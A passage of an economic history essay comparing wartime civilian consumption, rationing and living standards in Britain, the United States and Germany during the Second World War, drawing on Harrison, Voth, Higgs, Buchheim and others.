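Private motoring nearly vanished after ministers abolished the basic petrol ration in 1942. Clothing was scarcest in 1942–43, when the government cut the ration by about a quarter. Adults then bought about half as much clothing as before the war, and children about 60 percent as much. Some of the increase in travel, smoking and entertainment came from Allied servicemen stationed in Britain, so civilian consumption rose less than the raw totals did. Officials partly corrected for this by including the forces in the population figures for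 those categories.

The table's housing figure is misleading. Spending per civilian rose by 9 percent, but Hancock and Gowing call housing perhaps the most serious civilian shortage of the last years of the war. Rent and floor area per civilian can stay level while men leave for the forces and bombs damage the houses.

By the end of 1942 about 2.5 million families, perhaps one in five, were living in bombed houses that had received only first-aid repairs. Another 300,000 families had homes that the authorities had condemned as slums or would have condemned in peacetime. House building had almost stopped in 1939. Early in 1943 the War Cabinet approved repairs to some of the 97,000 houses that bombs had made uninhabitable, along with 3,000 new rural cottages, but the work went slowly. Ministers then hoped to finish all possible repairs by the end of 1944, but German flying bombs and rockets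 caused new damage.

### Britain, the United States and Canada

The three-country report concluded that British civilians had made substantially greater material sacrifices than Americans or Canadians. The table supports this conclusion but contradicts the claim in *Impact of War* (1945), an article in New Zealand's Evening Star, that British consumption fell sharply in every category. The article gives the share of the labour force in the armed forces or civil defence as 22 percent in Britain, 18 percent in the United States and 16 percent in Canada. British munitions workers also worked substantially longer hours than American ones.

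Output grew much more in the United States and Canada than in Britain, which made it easier for them to supply both armies and households. All three countries ran short of goods made from metals that arms factories needed. In Britain, anything that depended on imports also became scarce because shipping was short. British factories had also cut civilian production two years earlier than North American ones, so British shops and families used up their stocks sooner. Americans and Canadians were still drawing on theirs in 1944.

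The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because in 1939 the United States and Canada had not yet recovered from the Depression. Consumption per head rose only 4 percent from its 1941 level in the United States, where economists dispute even that increase, and 5 percent in Canada. Britain was also the only one of the three to end the war with less national capital than it had at the start, after allowing for the peacetime uses of arms factories, army trucks and merchant ships.

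### The minimum standard

By the end of 1941 ministers believed they could take little more from civilians. Their rule was to keep living standards and equipment from falling below "the minimum compatible with efficiency and high morale", but nobody knew where that minimum lay. Scientists were unsure how many calories people needed, and still less sure how much clothing or fuel. Ministers also had no way to calculate how many household goods, such as saucepans, the country required.

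The government learned mostly by trial and error how far it could cut the production of civilian goods. It could cut the production of cups, needles and pans sharply for a while, because households and shops had stocks. Once these had gone, people spent so long searching for pans that the time lost outweighed the savings. In the autumn of 1941 the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for most consumer goods, began licensing the production of pans, kettles and buckets so that factories made only essential designs. It extended similar controls to clothing, pottery, furniture and many other goods the following year, and it banned some products outright, including jewellery and bird cages. Even so, necessities for children, such as prams, shoes and rubber teats, remained very scarce. Births rose during the war, which officials had not expected.

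Ministers kept some inessential goods available because they thought exhausted people would work badly without them. In March 1942, despite a desperate shortage of ships, the government decided to keep importing as much tobacco as people wanted to smoke. That meant 112,000 tons in a year, at the expense of other cargoes. It also tolerated horse racing and cinemas. Restaurant meals remained unrationed, but new rules limited the number of courses and set a maximum charge of five shillings.

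Public opposition also limited government controls. It helped defeat a plan to ration fuel in 1942, and ministers would not force about 20,000 coal merchants to pool their orders, although this would have saved transport. Several bakers could still deliver bread in the same street, though no more than three times a week.

Hancock and Gowing judge that the degree of austerity was probably about right, because civilians contributed a great deal and morale stayed high. But civilians might have tolerated a lower standard of living, so this evidence doesn't show that Britain had reached the minimum. Harrison and Voth point out that no government knew how much civilians could endure, or wanted to find out. The British standard is better understood as the level ministers were willing to defend than as the minimum the country needed to keep fighting.

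### Feeding the country

Ministers protected the food supply more firmly than almost anything else. Food imports still fell from about 5.5 million tons per quarter in the first months of the war to 2.7 million in 1942. Between 1939 and 1942, imports fell by 94 percent for animal feed, 69 percent for butter and a third for wheat.

British farmers made up part of the loss by growing crops for people instead of animals. The government paid them to plough up grassland, and between 1939 and 1943 production of grain rose 81 percent and of potatoes 96 percent, while that of meat fell 36 percent. Harrison and Voth find that the farm workforce grew by more than a tenth, entirely from people who had not been working, and that the output of tractors rose 250 percent. Britain gave its farms more labour and better incentives than Germany had given its farms in the First World War.

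The changes in farming and diet saved an estimated 50 million tons of shipping capacity. Meals became duller, with more bread and potatoes and less sugar, fruit, fish and poultry. But average intake fell only slightly, from about 3,000 kilocalories a day before the war to between 2,800 and 2,900 in 1940–1943. The value of food consumed fell more because people had switched to cheaper calories.

### Coupons, points and priorities

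A shortage of this kind could still have left poor families hungry, because richer families could outbid them. The government therefore combined price controls with rationing. By the spring of 1945, rationing covered about half of consumer spending on goods, and about a third of spending on goods and services combined.

For basic foods such as butter, bacon and sugar, coupons entitled each person to a fixed amount. This was simple, but it worked badly for tinned and dried foods, which were too varied and too scarce for everyone to have a share of each. From 1941 each shopper instead received an allowance of points to spend across a range of these goods. Officials gave each item a points value as well as a money price, and could raise the points value of foods that sold out and lower it for those that went unsold. This let people choose the foods they liked without the rich getting more.

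The government rationed clothing in a similar way. The first yearly allowance, in 1941, was 66 coupons, and a man's suit took 26. Everyone had the same number, so rationing was harder on families with few old clothes to fall back on. Coupons did not lower prices, so the government also promoted "utility" clothes, which manufacturers made to set specifications and sold at controlled prices.

Officials also considered a points scheme for pans, crockery and bed linen, but there was too little to share out. The total supply available to households was worth about £20 million a year, less than half the value of the sweets ration. Once new households had what they needed, the general ration would have been worth less than twopence a week per person. The government instead reserved new furniture for people such as newly married couples and families who had lost their homes to bombs.

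Bread and potatoes stayed off the ration throughout the war, so people whose work demanded more energy than the fixed rations supplied could fill up on bread. The system depended on having enough grain and potatoes, which Germany had lacked in the winter of 1916–17.

From July 1940 the National Milk Scheme offered pregnant women, nursing mothers and children under five a pint of milk a day at less than half the normal price, or free if the family was poor. Other adults shared what was left, which varied with the season. This was also a ration hierarchy, but it was based on physical need and favoured many people who did no war work.

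The government held down the cost of necessities with subsidies, which grew from £72 million in 1940 to £215 million in 1944. Wage rates rose less than the cost of living early in the war, but by the spring of 1944 they had risen 11 percent more. Many families still had to manage on little. At the start of 1942, a private's wife with two children had 38 shillings a week, including the part of his pay he had to send her. Criticism in Parliament helped raise this to 60 shillings by 1944. Coal miners, whose earnings ranked about 59th among some hundred industries, resented neighbours who earned more in munitions factories, and won a large rise in 1942.

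### Was the diet healthy?

Late in 1939, two Cambridge nutrition scientists, Robert McCance and Elsie Widdowson, began testing a much harsher diet to see whether people could stay fit on what Britain might provide if submarines stopped all food imports. For about three months they and a few volunteers lived on weekly allowances of one egg, a pound of meat, four ounces of fish and four ounces of margarine, with a quarter of a pint of milk a day. They could eat as much wholemeal bread, potatoes and vegetables as they liked. They then spent two weeks walking, climbing and cycling in the Lake District to test whether they could still do hard physical work.

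The volunteers in the rationing experiment stayed healthy and performed well. They complained mainly that eating so much starch took a long time and caused a great deal of wind. Calcium was also a concern because wholemeal bread hinders its absorption, and the government later had chalk added to flour. *An Experimental Study of Rationing* (1946) reported reassuring results, but the volunteers were a handful of fit, motivated adults, with no children or old people among them. The experiment also had no comparison group, and three months was too short to reveal slow deficiencies.

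Harrison and Voth report that, nationally, adult mortality rose in 1939 and 1940, fell below its prewar level by 1942 and kept falling, while infant mortality rose in 1940 and then fell. Notified cases of tuberculosis of the lungs rose from 11.2 per 10,000 people in 1939 to 13.3 in 1943, possibly in part because of overcrowding. But nothing in Britain's death rates resembles the German experience of 1917 and 1918.

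Less sugar may even have done some people good. Sugar rationing outlasted the war and ended in September 1953, after which average consumption roughly doubled, from about 40 grams a day to about 80. To test the effect on health, Tadeja Gracner, Claire Boone and Paul Gertler, in a 2024 study in *Science*, compared some 60,000 people in the UK Biobank health study who were born between October 1951 and March 1956 and had therefore spent different parts of their early lives under rationing.

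Rationing in the first 1,000 days after conception reduced the later risk of type 2 diabetes by about 35 percent and delayed its onset by about four years. It also reduced the risk of high blood pressure by about 20 percent and delayed its onset by about two years. Rationing during pregnancy alone accounted for roughly a third of the reduction in risk.

The study's design is strong because parents could hardly have timed their children's births around the end of rationing. But controls on butter and meat ended in 1954, and the volunteers in UK Biobank are healthier than the average Briton. Consumption of most other foods changed little, which makes sugar the most likely explanation. The study concerns peacetime children, so it cannot show how the war affected health overall, but it does show why the value of food consumed can fall without an equal loss of health.

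### Shipping and the Bengal famine

Protecting British diets required ships that other parts of the empire also needed. In January 1943 Churchill's government cut sailings to the Indian Ocean by more than half, largely to rebuild supplies at home. That year famine in Bengal, in British India, killed perhaps two to three million people; Broadberry and Harrison put the loss at between 3 and 5 percent of the population. The authorities in India asked for 500,000 tons of grain, but the War Cabinet agreed to send only part of it. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bengal had nearly its usual amount of food but that wartime inflation made it too expensive for rural labourers. The historian Cormac Ó Gráda thinks the harvest really was short and that Britain put the war effort before relief. Madhusree Mukerjee, in *Churchill's Secret War* (2010), places much of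 the blame on Churchill himself. His defenders point to Japan's conquest of Burma, which ended rice imports from there, to the failings of Bengal's provincial government and to the worldwide shortage of ships. Those causes were real, but on Harrison and Voth's figures British food stocks grew by about two million tons during 1943, to 15.8 million, compared with 10.5 million before the war. A good home harvest may explain part of that growth, but it also made ships easier to divert by reducing Britain's need for imports. Even if Britain did not cause the original shortage, it bears a large share of the responsibility for the death toll.

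## The United States, 1941–1945

The United States supplied much of what sustained Britain. During the war, it sent its allies about $32.5 billion of goods under Lend-Lease. Its armed forces grew from 1.6 million people in 1941 to 11.4 million in 1944, and military spending passed 40 percent of output. Official figures nevertheless show Americans consuming more in 1944 than before the war. The economist Robert Higgs, in *Wartime Prosperity?* (1992), argued that these figures are misleading and that civilians lived worse than they had in 1941.

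### Where the extra output came from

Harrison puts American output, in 1990 prices, at $800 billion in 1938, $943 billion in 1940, $1,094 billion in 1941 and $1,499 billion in 1944. Output nearly doubled in those six years, partly because the United States started with much more idle capacity than any other great power. In 1939, output was still about a fifth below its long-run trend.

According to Christopher Tassava, the number of unemployed Americans fell from 8.1 million in 1940, or 14.6 percent of the civilian labour force, to 0.7 million in 1944. Over the same period civilian employment grew by 6.4 million and the armed forces by 10.9 million, a total of about 17.3 million people. Nearly 7.5 million of them had been unemployed. The rest came from population growth and from women, teenagers who left school and people who came out of retirement.

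The number of people working or serving in the armed forces rose by 36 percent between 1940 and 1944, while output rose by 59 percent. If each newcomer added as much as the average person already at work, newcomers account for roughly three fifths of the growth in output, and the formerly unemployed among them for about a quarter of the growth. The unemployed account for less if people on government relief work in 1940 are counted as employed, as the economist Michael Darby does.

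Longer hours and new factories explain much of the remainder. The average week in manufacturing lengthened from 38 hours to 45. In *World War II*, the economic historians Jaworski and Fishback (2014) put new capital investment at over $26 billion and the federal government's share at nearly three quarters.

The United States ran out of idle factories before it ran out of idle workers. In *The End of the Great Depression 1939-41*, Gordon and Krenn (2010) estimated the fiscal multiplier, the amount by which output rises when the government spends an extra dollar. If the multiplier is above one, civilian output grows along with military output, but if it is below one, civilian output falls as military output grows. Their estimate is 1.80 when the period studied ends in mid-1941 and only 0.88 when it ends in December 1941.

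Private consumption and investment both fell in late 1941, while millions of people were still looking for work. By then car makers could not get enough steel, and aircraft production used so much aluminium that even kettles and zips became scarce. In a VoxEU column, Price Fishback cites an estimated multiplier of 0.6 for Second World War spending, which implies that each dollar the government spent displaced 40 cents of private activity. Private investment fell the most. Higgs reports that it dropped by 64 percent between 1941 and 1943 and never rose above 55 percent of its 1941 level during the war.

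### What the official figures leave out

The table compares the official series for total consumption with Higgs's own estimate of consumption per head, which uses a different price index.

| 1939 = 100 | Official series, total consumption | Higgs's series, consumption per head |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 104.6 | 104.2 |
| 1941 | 110.5 | 108.7 |
| 1942 | 109.8 | 104.2 |
| 1943 | 112.4 | 101.9 |
| 1944 | 115.9 | 102.0 |
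| 1945 | 123.4 | 106.8 |
| 1946 | 136.3 | 126.1 |

Even in the official series, consumption per head hardly changed between 1941 and 1944, because total consumption rose by only 5 percent while the population grew by more than 1 percent a year. Jaworski and Fishback report that consumption per head rose by nearly 25 percent between 1939 and 1945, but the series in their table matches one for total consumption.

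Higgs's main objection is that official price indices understate wartime inflation. From May 1942 the government forbade most sellers to charge more than the highest price they had charged that March. A clothing firm could obey the rule and still make its customers pay more by dropping its cheapest shirt or using thinner cloth. Other sellers broke the law. The official index missed many of these increases.

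Some goods had no price because nobody was making them. Manufacturers stopped producing cars and most household appliances, and builders stopped putting up ordinary civilian houses. A family that had planned to buy a car in 1943 had to save the money or spend it on something it wanted less. Consumption figures include the substitute at its full price but don't measure the family's disappointment. Families could still drive the cars they already owned, so they lost less at first than the fall in sales suggests, but the government rationed petrol and tyres, and the cars wore out.

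Higgs also challenges the output figures. He excludes all military spending because he regards it as a cost of protecting the economy, one that gives households nothing to consume. The remaining output fell by 14 percent between 1941 and 1943, then rose by almost 27 percent in 1946. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national accounting, thought arms should count as output during a war for survival, when victory is an aim in its own right. Higgs has the better measure of what was available for civilian use, but the choice of measure does not change how much households bought.

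### How much the price correction matters

Higgs's own figures show how much the result depends on the estimate of prices. Between 1941 and 1944, consumer spending per head rose by 29 percent in current dollars. If prices rose by about 28 percent, as the official index implies, people bought 1 percent more. The economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz estimated that the true price level in 1944 was 7.7 percent above the official one. On that estimate, prices rose by 37.5 percent and people bought 6 percent less.

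Other economists found smaller or larger errors. Geofrey Mills and Hugh Rockoff put the understatement in 1944 at 4.9 percent, while Kuznets's index differed from the official one by 13.4 percent. The table shows the same spending figures with each correction applied. The last column divides spending by the number of civilians alone, for reasons explained below.

| Price index | Correction to 1944 prices | Consumption per head, 1941–44 | Consumption per civilian, 1941–44 |
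|---|---|---|---|
| Official | none | +1% | +8% |
| Mills and Rockoff | 4.9% | −4% | +3% |
| Friedman and Schwartz | 7.7% | −6% | 0% |
| Kuznets | 13.4% | −11% | −5% |

The choice of price index changes the result more than any other adjustment, by up to 12 percentage points. The largest correction, which uses Kuznets's index, is also the least suitable for measuring consumption, because the index covers the whole economy and much of his disagreement with the official statisticians was about the price of munitions. His own consumption series rises about as much as the official one.

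The Friedman–Schwartz index, which Higgs preferred, also covers munitions. Higgs admitted that using it for consumer goods was risky, but he expected it to understate consumer inflation because munitions prices rose much less than civilian ones. Rockoff's earlier work is more relevant because it examines the consumer price index itself. He found that the official index was between 4.8 and 7.3 percent too low in June 1946, and thought the true error was, if anything, larger.

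The jump in inflation after controls ended supports a correction of this kind. Tassava quotes Rockoff's figures for inflation, which ran at an annual rate of 10.3 percent in the six months before April 1942, 3.5 percent under the strictest controls and 28 percent in the six months after June 1946. Some of the inflation recorded after June 1946 was probably wartime inflation that the index had missed. The official figures therefore also overstate postwar inflation and understate the recovery of consumption in 1946.

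The historian Harold Vatter raised a different objection, which Higgs reports in a footnote. The civilian population fell by nearly five million between 1941 and 1944 as men joined the armed forces, so consumption per civilian held up better than consumption per head of the whole population. The armed forces grew from about 1 percent of the population to 8 percent. Excluding them raises 1944 consumption per head by about 7 percent relative to 1941, which cancels the entire fall that Higgs found.

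Higgs accepted the arithmetic but found it unsettling, because it suggests that civilians could become better off by conscripting their neighbours. His objection is fair as a point about national welfare, since more than 400,000 American servicemen died and about 670,000 were wounded. But Vatter's divisor, the civilian population, is right for the narrower question of how civilians lived. It somewhat overstates their consumption, because soldiers also spent part of their pay on consumer goods.

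The average civilian probably bought about as much in 1944 as in 1941, or a few percent more. The 1945 three-country report found a rise of 4 percent. Fishback overstates the decline when he writes that, at corrected prices, consumption per person was below its 1940 level throughout the war. In Higgs's series, it was below that level in 1943 and 1944, but equal to it in 1942 and above it in 1945.

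Although civilian purchases held steady, life became harder. Goods were often of lower quality, and shoppers spent time queuing and looking for sellers who would accept the controlled price. People also worked much harder. Coal miners' average working week increased by more than half, night shifts spread, and the rate of disabling injuries per hour worked in manufacturing rose by over 30 percent between 1940 and 1943.

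That was a clear loss for people who already had steady jobs in 1941, but longer hours were partly a gain for those who had spent years looking for work. Higgs himself thinks civilians were probably better off on average than in the 1930s. People with low incomes gained disproportionately. Jaworski and Fishback report that the top tenth of earners' share of income fell from 44 percent in 1940 to 32 percent in 1944, and that black workers in defence industries earned about 15 percent more than similar black workers elsewhere. But in parts of the rural Deep South, living standards stagnated or fell.

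### More food, worse housing

Americans ate well during the war. The three-country report estimated that food purchases rose 8 percent. The dispute over wartime inflation affects this estimate less because the report relied mainly on prewar prices.

The government still rationed meat, sugar, coffee, cheese and processed foods, even though the total food supply had grown. Wages rose by about 65 percent during the war, so many families could afford meat they had gone without in the Depression, and at controlled prices they would have emptied the shops. The armed forces also had first claim on food, and large amounts went to Britain. Rationing limited how much more Americans could eat, unlike in Germany in 1917, where it divided up too little food to live on.

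Housing got worse, especially in towns where war industry was growing. Millions of people moved to take jobs in shipyards and aircraft plants just as ordinary house building stopped. The government paid for some new housing in these areas under an act of October 1940, but many migrants still crowded into poor lodgings. Where demand had risen most, officials cut rents back to prewar levels. This protected tenants from being priced out but gave landlords little reason to make repairs.

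Home ownership rose by 10 percentage points between 1940 and 1945, but this rise added hardly any houses to the country's supply. Jaworski and Fishback attribute it to rent control. Landlords who could not raise rents sold their houses to families who had savings and few other things to buy.

### What spare capacity made possible

If American output in 1940 is set at 100 units, the military used 2 and left 98 for civilian uses. In 1944 output was 159 units. At constant prices the military used 45 percent of that, or about 72 units, which left 87 for civilian uses. Much of the fall from 98 to 87 was in investment, and household consumption stayed roughly the same.

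If output had stayed at 100, a war effort of 72 units would have left only 28 for civilian uses. That is an extreme case, since even a fully employed economy can raise output by lengthening hours, drawing in people who were not looking for work and building new plant. A more modest comparison removes only the output of the formerly unemployed, about 16 units on the estimate above. The same war effort would then have left 71 units for civilian uses instead of 87. Private investment had already fallen by about half, so most of the missing 16 would have had to come from households. This comparison probably still understates the value of slack, because it omits idle factories and people who had stopped looking for work for lack of jobs.

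An economy can use up its spare capacity only once. By official figures, US consumption rose by almost 6 percent between 1940 and 1941, when factories still had room to expand and the military took 11 percent of output. Once key industries reached capacity, consumption largely stopped rising until 1945, although output grew by another 37 percent between 1941 and 1944. The Soviet Union had no such spare capacity, because its economy was already short of labour in the late 1930s. Harrison finds that it could speed up rearmament only by taking resources from civilians, above all from household consumption.

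## Germany, 1939–1945

Germany had less spare capacity than the United States when it went to war. Abelshauser (1999), in *Kriegswirtschaft und Wirtschaftswunder*, reports that six million unemployed had returned to work by 1937 and that employers were already short of labour. War spending nevertheless reached 70 percent of output by 1943. Historians have argued since 1945 about when German civilians' living standards began to suffer, and about how much of the war's economic burden the regime shifted to other countries.

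### How far consumption fell

Harrison and Voth reproduce two series for total civilian consumption. One comes from Burton Klein, an American economist who worked on the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, and the other from the British Bombing Survey Unit. The last column of the table shows Klein's totals divided by population.

| Year | Klein, billion marks at 1939 prices | Klein, total (1939 = 100) | British survey, total (1939 = 100) | Klein, per head (1938 = 100) |
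|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 70 | 99 | – | 100 |
| 1939 | 71 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| 1940 | 66 | 93 | 93 | 88 |
| 1941 | 62 | 87 | 90 | 83 |
| 1942 | 57 | 80 | 81 | 76 |
| 1943 | 57 | 80 | 81 | 76 |
| 1944 | 53 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

The per-head column assumes about 75 million people in 1938 and 80 million from 1939, and that Klein's totals cover the same territory.

Both totals show that consumption fell by about a quarter between 1939 and 1944. Per head, consumption in 1944 was about 20 percent below 1936 and 29 percent below 1938. Klein put total consumer spending in 1936 at 55.8 billion marks, only 5 percent above his figure for 1944, but Germany had some 12 million fewer people in 1936 because it had not yet annexed Austria and the Sudetenland, whose households later added to the total.

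These per-head figures include soldiers, so they overstate the loss to civilians. Buchheim (2010), in *Der Mythos vom „Wohlleben“*, puts the German civilian population during the war at about 70 million. On that figure, consumption per civilian fell by roughly 20 percent between 1938 and 1944. But the regime brought more than seven million foreign workers into Germany, and they had to live on the same supplies. If they are counted as full consumers, the fall was about 27 percent. The true figure probably lies in between, because many foreign workers received less than Germans did.

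Some industrial sales figures also overstate what households received, because they include army purchases. Sales by the textile, leather and clothing industries fell by about 13 percent in real terms between 1939 and 1942–43. But the army was buying almost 30 percent more, so sales to everyone else were down by 20 percent in 1943. Those other buyers included the police, the SS and the labour service as well as households.

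The quality of goods declined in ways that no price index fully captured. Millers turned 95 percent of rye grain into flour in 1943–44, compared with 78 percent before the war, which made more bread but also made it coarser. Brewers weakened beer, and dairies removed fat from milk and butter. In 1943 more than a fifth of the raw material for German textiles was paper.

Average weekly wages rose by about 14 percent between 1938 and 1944 and the official cost of living rose by 13 percent, so on paper workers lost nothing. But families could not find goods to buy, and from 1939 to 1943 they deposited over 40 billion marks more in savings banks than they withdrew. The currency reform of 1948 wiped out most of these savings.

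### Did Hitler spare civilians until 1942?

In March 1945 the US air force assembled a group of economists, including Klein and the British economist Nicholas Kaldor, to measure what bombing had done to German industry. Rolf Wagenführ, who had compiled the German statistics for Albert Speer, the armaments minister, guided them through the figures. His index showed war production tripling between early 1941 and the summer of 1944, during the bombing. The economists reasoned that an economy that could do this must have had a great deal in reserve.

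Kaldor concluded that Germany had not fought a total war or demanded ruthless sacrifices from its own people. He argued that Hitler had counted on a series of short campaigns, which required as many well-equipped divisions as possible at the outset, but not the steel, machine tools and factories to replace losses for years. Klein took a similar view in 1959. The British historian Alan Milward gave the classic account of a "Blitzkrieg economy", in which the war caused Germans very little hardship until early 1942. By then the army had stalled in Russia and the United States had entered the war, and Hitler had to mobilize in earnest.

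Weapons production seems to support this account, but the resources that Germany did not put into weapons went to a larger army rather than to civilians. In the American estimates that Harrison uses, German munitions output was no higher in 1941 than in 1940, while British output nearly doubled. Germany spent 1.90 marks on munitions for every mark of military pay in 1939, but only 0.80 in 1941.

Richard Overy used evidence on living standards to challenge the theory. The regime had deliberately held consumption down before the war to pay for rearmament, and once the war began Hitler personally pressed to devote more of the economy to it. In Overy's reading, Hitler wanted civilians to have a minimum, shared evenly enough to prevent another turnip winter. Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), added that Germany invested heavily in arms plants and raw materials in the early years,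 and that much of Speer's later "miracle" came from this investment.

Klein's own figures support Overy. Government spending rose by 32 billion marks between 1939 and 1941, and by the same amount between 1941 and 1943. The table shows where each increase came from, at 1939 prices.

| Source (billion marks) | 1939–41 | 1941–43 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher output | 2 | 19 |
| Higher net imports | 14 | 6 |
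| Lower consumption | 9 | 5 |
| Lower investment | 7 | 2 |
| **Increase in government spending** | **32** | **32** |

Klein's figures show that civilians lost more consumption before 1942 than in the two years that followed. The British survey's series divides the loss almost evenly between the two periods. Neither series supports the view that the regime spared civilians until 1942. Harrison and Voth warn that Klein's figures are only a rough guide. The economic historian Jonas Scherner has found that industry alone invested as much in 1941–43 as Klein estimated for the entire economy, so Klein's investment figures are unreliable.

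The older view is partly right. By 1941 consumption had fallen by 10 percent in Germany and 19 percent in Britain, according to the British survey, and Germany's decline did not exceed Britain's until 1944. But German living standards in 1939 were still below those of the late 1920s. When officials in Berlin compared the two countries' rations in June 1942, bread, potatoes and coffee were unrationed in Britain, and the British meat ration was a third to two thirds higher than Germany's. Buchheim judges that the British were then eating almost as well as Germans had in the autumn of 1939.

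### Who paid for the war?

In *Hitlers Volksstaat* (2005), the historian Götz Aly explained German loyalty differently. He wrote that Germans lived better during the war than ever before because Jews and foreigners covered about 70 percent of the war's running costs. In his account, plunder kept the population contented, and the regime went on robbing and killing partly to keep it that way.

Tooze and Buchheim both replied that year that Aly had left out the debt. Suppose a government spends 100 by borrowing 60, raising 12 in taxes at home and taking 28 from abroad. Foreigners then supply 70 percent of its revenue but only 28 percent of its spending. Borrowing the 60 does not reduce the burden, because the steel and labour it buys are used up at once. In Germany, the state borrowed the savings that families could not spend.

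In Klein's accounts, net imports between 1940 and 1943 came to 65 billion marks and government spending to 341 billion, so foreigners covered about 19 percent of that spending. This figure is too low because it omits goods that German troops seized or bought abroad and consumed there. Hein Klemann and Sergei Kudryashov estimate that occupied and dependent Europe contributed 93.6 billion marks over the whole war. Even if all of it had arrived between 1940 and 1943, it would have covered only 27 percent of government spending in those years.

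Aly also emphasized the food, cloth and spirits that soldiers sent or carried home. In 1942 the regime allowed men on leave to bring back as much food as they could carry. But soldiers often paid inflated black-market prices, and there were 70 million civilians at home. Buchheim puts the real value of the goods at a few pfennigs per person per week. Some families benefited greatly, but the goods could not have changed average living standards much.

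Organized plunder mattered far more. Between 1939–40 and 1943–44, foreign deliveries supplied about 12 percent of the grain and a fifth of the meat that German soldiers and civilians consumed. Up to 2.5 million foreign workers and prisoners of war also kept the farm workforce at its prewar size. Farm output in 1943 was only 10 percent below its 1939 level, whereas in 1917 it was 40 percent below its 1913 level. Aly is therefore right that Germans owed much of their food to other people's losses, but he is wrong that the plunder made them comfortable.

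A small elite did live in comfort. In 1942 investigators discovered that a Berlin grocer had been supplying ministers and generals without ration coupons. The household of the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, had received 125 kilograms of poultry, along with much other food. Hitler hushed the matter up, and only the grocer was arrested. He killed himself in custody.

### Rations from 1939 to the collapse

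Germany began rationing food a few days before it invaded Poland, and soon had an elaborate hierarchy of rations. People who did heavy work, worked long hours or worked at night received supplements, and children had their own ration scales. Adults without a supplement were called "ordinary consumers" and made up about 55 percent of those who depended entirely on ration cards. The table tracks their rations of the three main foods, bread, meat and fat, using figures that Buchheim took from the papers of a wartime food researcher. The last column is calculated at 240 kilocalories per 100 grams of bread or meat and 750 per 100 grams of fat.

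| From | Bread (grams a week) | Meat (grams a week) | Fat (grams a week) | Kilocalories a day from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | 2,400 | 500 | 269 | 1,280 |
| June 1941 | 2,250 | 400 | 269 | 1,200 |
| April 1942 | 2,000 | 300 | 206 | 1,010 |
| October 1942 | 2,250 | 350 | 206 | 1,110 |
| May 1943 | 2,325 | 250 | 219 | 1,120 |
| September 1943 | 2,425 | 250 | 219 | 1,150 |
| October 1944 | 2,225 | 250 | 219 | 1,080 |
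| April 1945 | 1,700 | 250 | 125 | 800 |

People also ate potatoes, vegetables, sugar, jam and cereals, so these figures show the direction of change better than the level. For the whole ration, Harrison and Voth give a daily average per member of a worker's family, which fell from 2,435 kilocalories in 1939–40 to 1,928 in 1941–42, 1,671 in 1944–45 and 1,412 in 1945–46. Buchheim's source gives a higher average for 1942–43, 2,410 for everyone who relied on ration cards, compared with 2,078 in the family series. The two may treat potatoes and other foods differently.

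The ration cut of April 1942 followed from the poor harvest of 1940, when the bread grain crop was 22 percent smaller than in 1939. Officials kept up the bread ration by drawing down grain stocks, which fell from 4.6 million tons in July 1940 to less than 1 million a year later. By the spring of 1942 officials could no longer be sure of feeding the population until the next harvest. Meat was also scarce because farmers were short of feed, and commercial pig slaughter had fallen by more than half. The government cut the main rations by up to a quarter and put potatoes on a national ration card.

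Secret police reports described workers who complained of constant hunger and said that the First World War had been better. The workers were mistaken, since the bread ration in 1916 had been only 1,400 grams a week. But the Nazi leadership feared this comparison more than any other. In October, after the new harvest, it restored the bread ration in full and the meat ration in part, and left the fat ration unchanged. For an ordinary consumer, this replaced just over half of the calories lost in April from the three main foods.

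The government cut the meat ration again in May 1943, to half its 1940 level. Herbert Backe, the leading official in the food ministry, said that farmers could not slaughter more animals without destroying the herds that produced butter. Many people linked the cut to recent defeats and predicted more cuts and more defeats. In July Martin Bormann, the head of the Nazi Party chancellery, barred the police from checking people who went to the countryside to buy fruit and vegetables privately.

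#### Who went short

The average diet was better than the ration cards suggest. Until the summer of 1944, civilians had about 2,800 kilocalories of food available per person per day, only a tenth less than before the war. They ate less than half as much meat and just over half as much fat as before, and replaced them with a third more potatoes and 50 percent more vegetables, including a lot of cabbage. But the average included farm households, which had over 3,700 kilocalories per person per day in 1942–43 and often sold some of their surplus illegally.

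A German study of 1942–43 compared rations with estimated needs. Children under 14 received 30 to 150 percent more than they needed, while workers with supplements received about 85 percent of their needs. Families evened this out by sharing food. One model family, with a husband in heavy work and children aged 12 years, 7 years and 18 months, received 12,630 kilocalories a day and needed at most 11,400. If the children had been four years older, the family's rations would have fallen slightly short.

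Adults without children had nobody to share rations with. About seven million ordinary consumers did physical work that did not qualify for a supplement, and their rations met only three quarters of their needs. Even office work was hard to sustain on the official rations. A Berlin medical student who ate exactly his ration for four weeks in early 1942, before the April cut, lost 3.5 percent of his weight. An SS report of May 1943 claimed that teachers, civil servants and other "intellectual workers" had lost an average of 15 kilograms or more. That average is hard to believe, but the student's experiment suggests that weight loss was common.

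Jews were at the bottom of the hierarchy. The authorities denied them special allocations from 1939, and in October 1942 stopped issuing meat and clothing cards to those still in Germany.

From early 1944 the food supply deteriorated steadily. Germany was losing the territories that had sent it food, and it now had to feed the armies that had lived off those territories. Officials disguised cuts in the fat ration by issuing fatty pork instead, some of it from herds driven back from the approaching front. Until 1943 the death rate in Germany had been no higher than in England and Wales. In Bavaria, where records continue past that year, the death rate rose in 1944 from 12.2 to 19.1 per thousand in the towns, a figure that may include air-raid victims, and from 12.7 to 14.5 in the countryside.

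The historian Thomas Schlemmer notes that people who lived through the war as children often say they went hungry after it, not during it. The ration figures support this, at least for families that could share their rations. Rations were lowest in 1945–46, when Germany could no longer draw food from an empire.

### Clothing and housing

The regime protected the supply of clothing much less than the supply of food. An adult's first two clothing cards, issued in 1939 and 1940, were worth about 11 points a month, and a dress took 42. The allowance fell to 8½ points in late 1941 and 5 in 1943. Shoes required a separate permit, which nobody with two usable pairs could get. In August 1943 officials suspended adults' clothing cards so that most of the remaining clothing could go to people who had lost their belongings in air raids. Buchheim concludes that from then on an adult whose home was intact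 could normally buy no new clothes.

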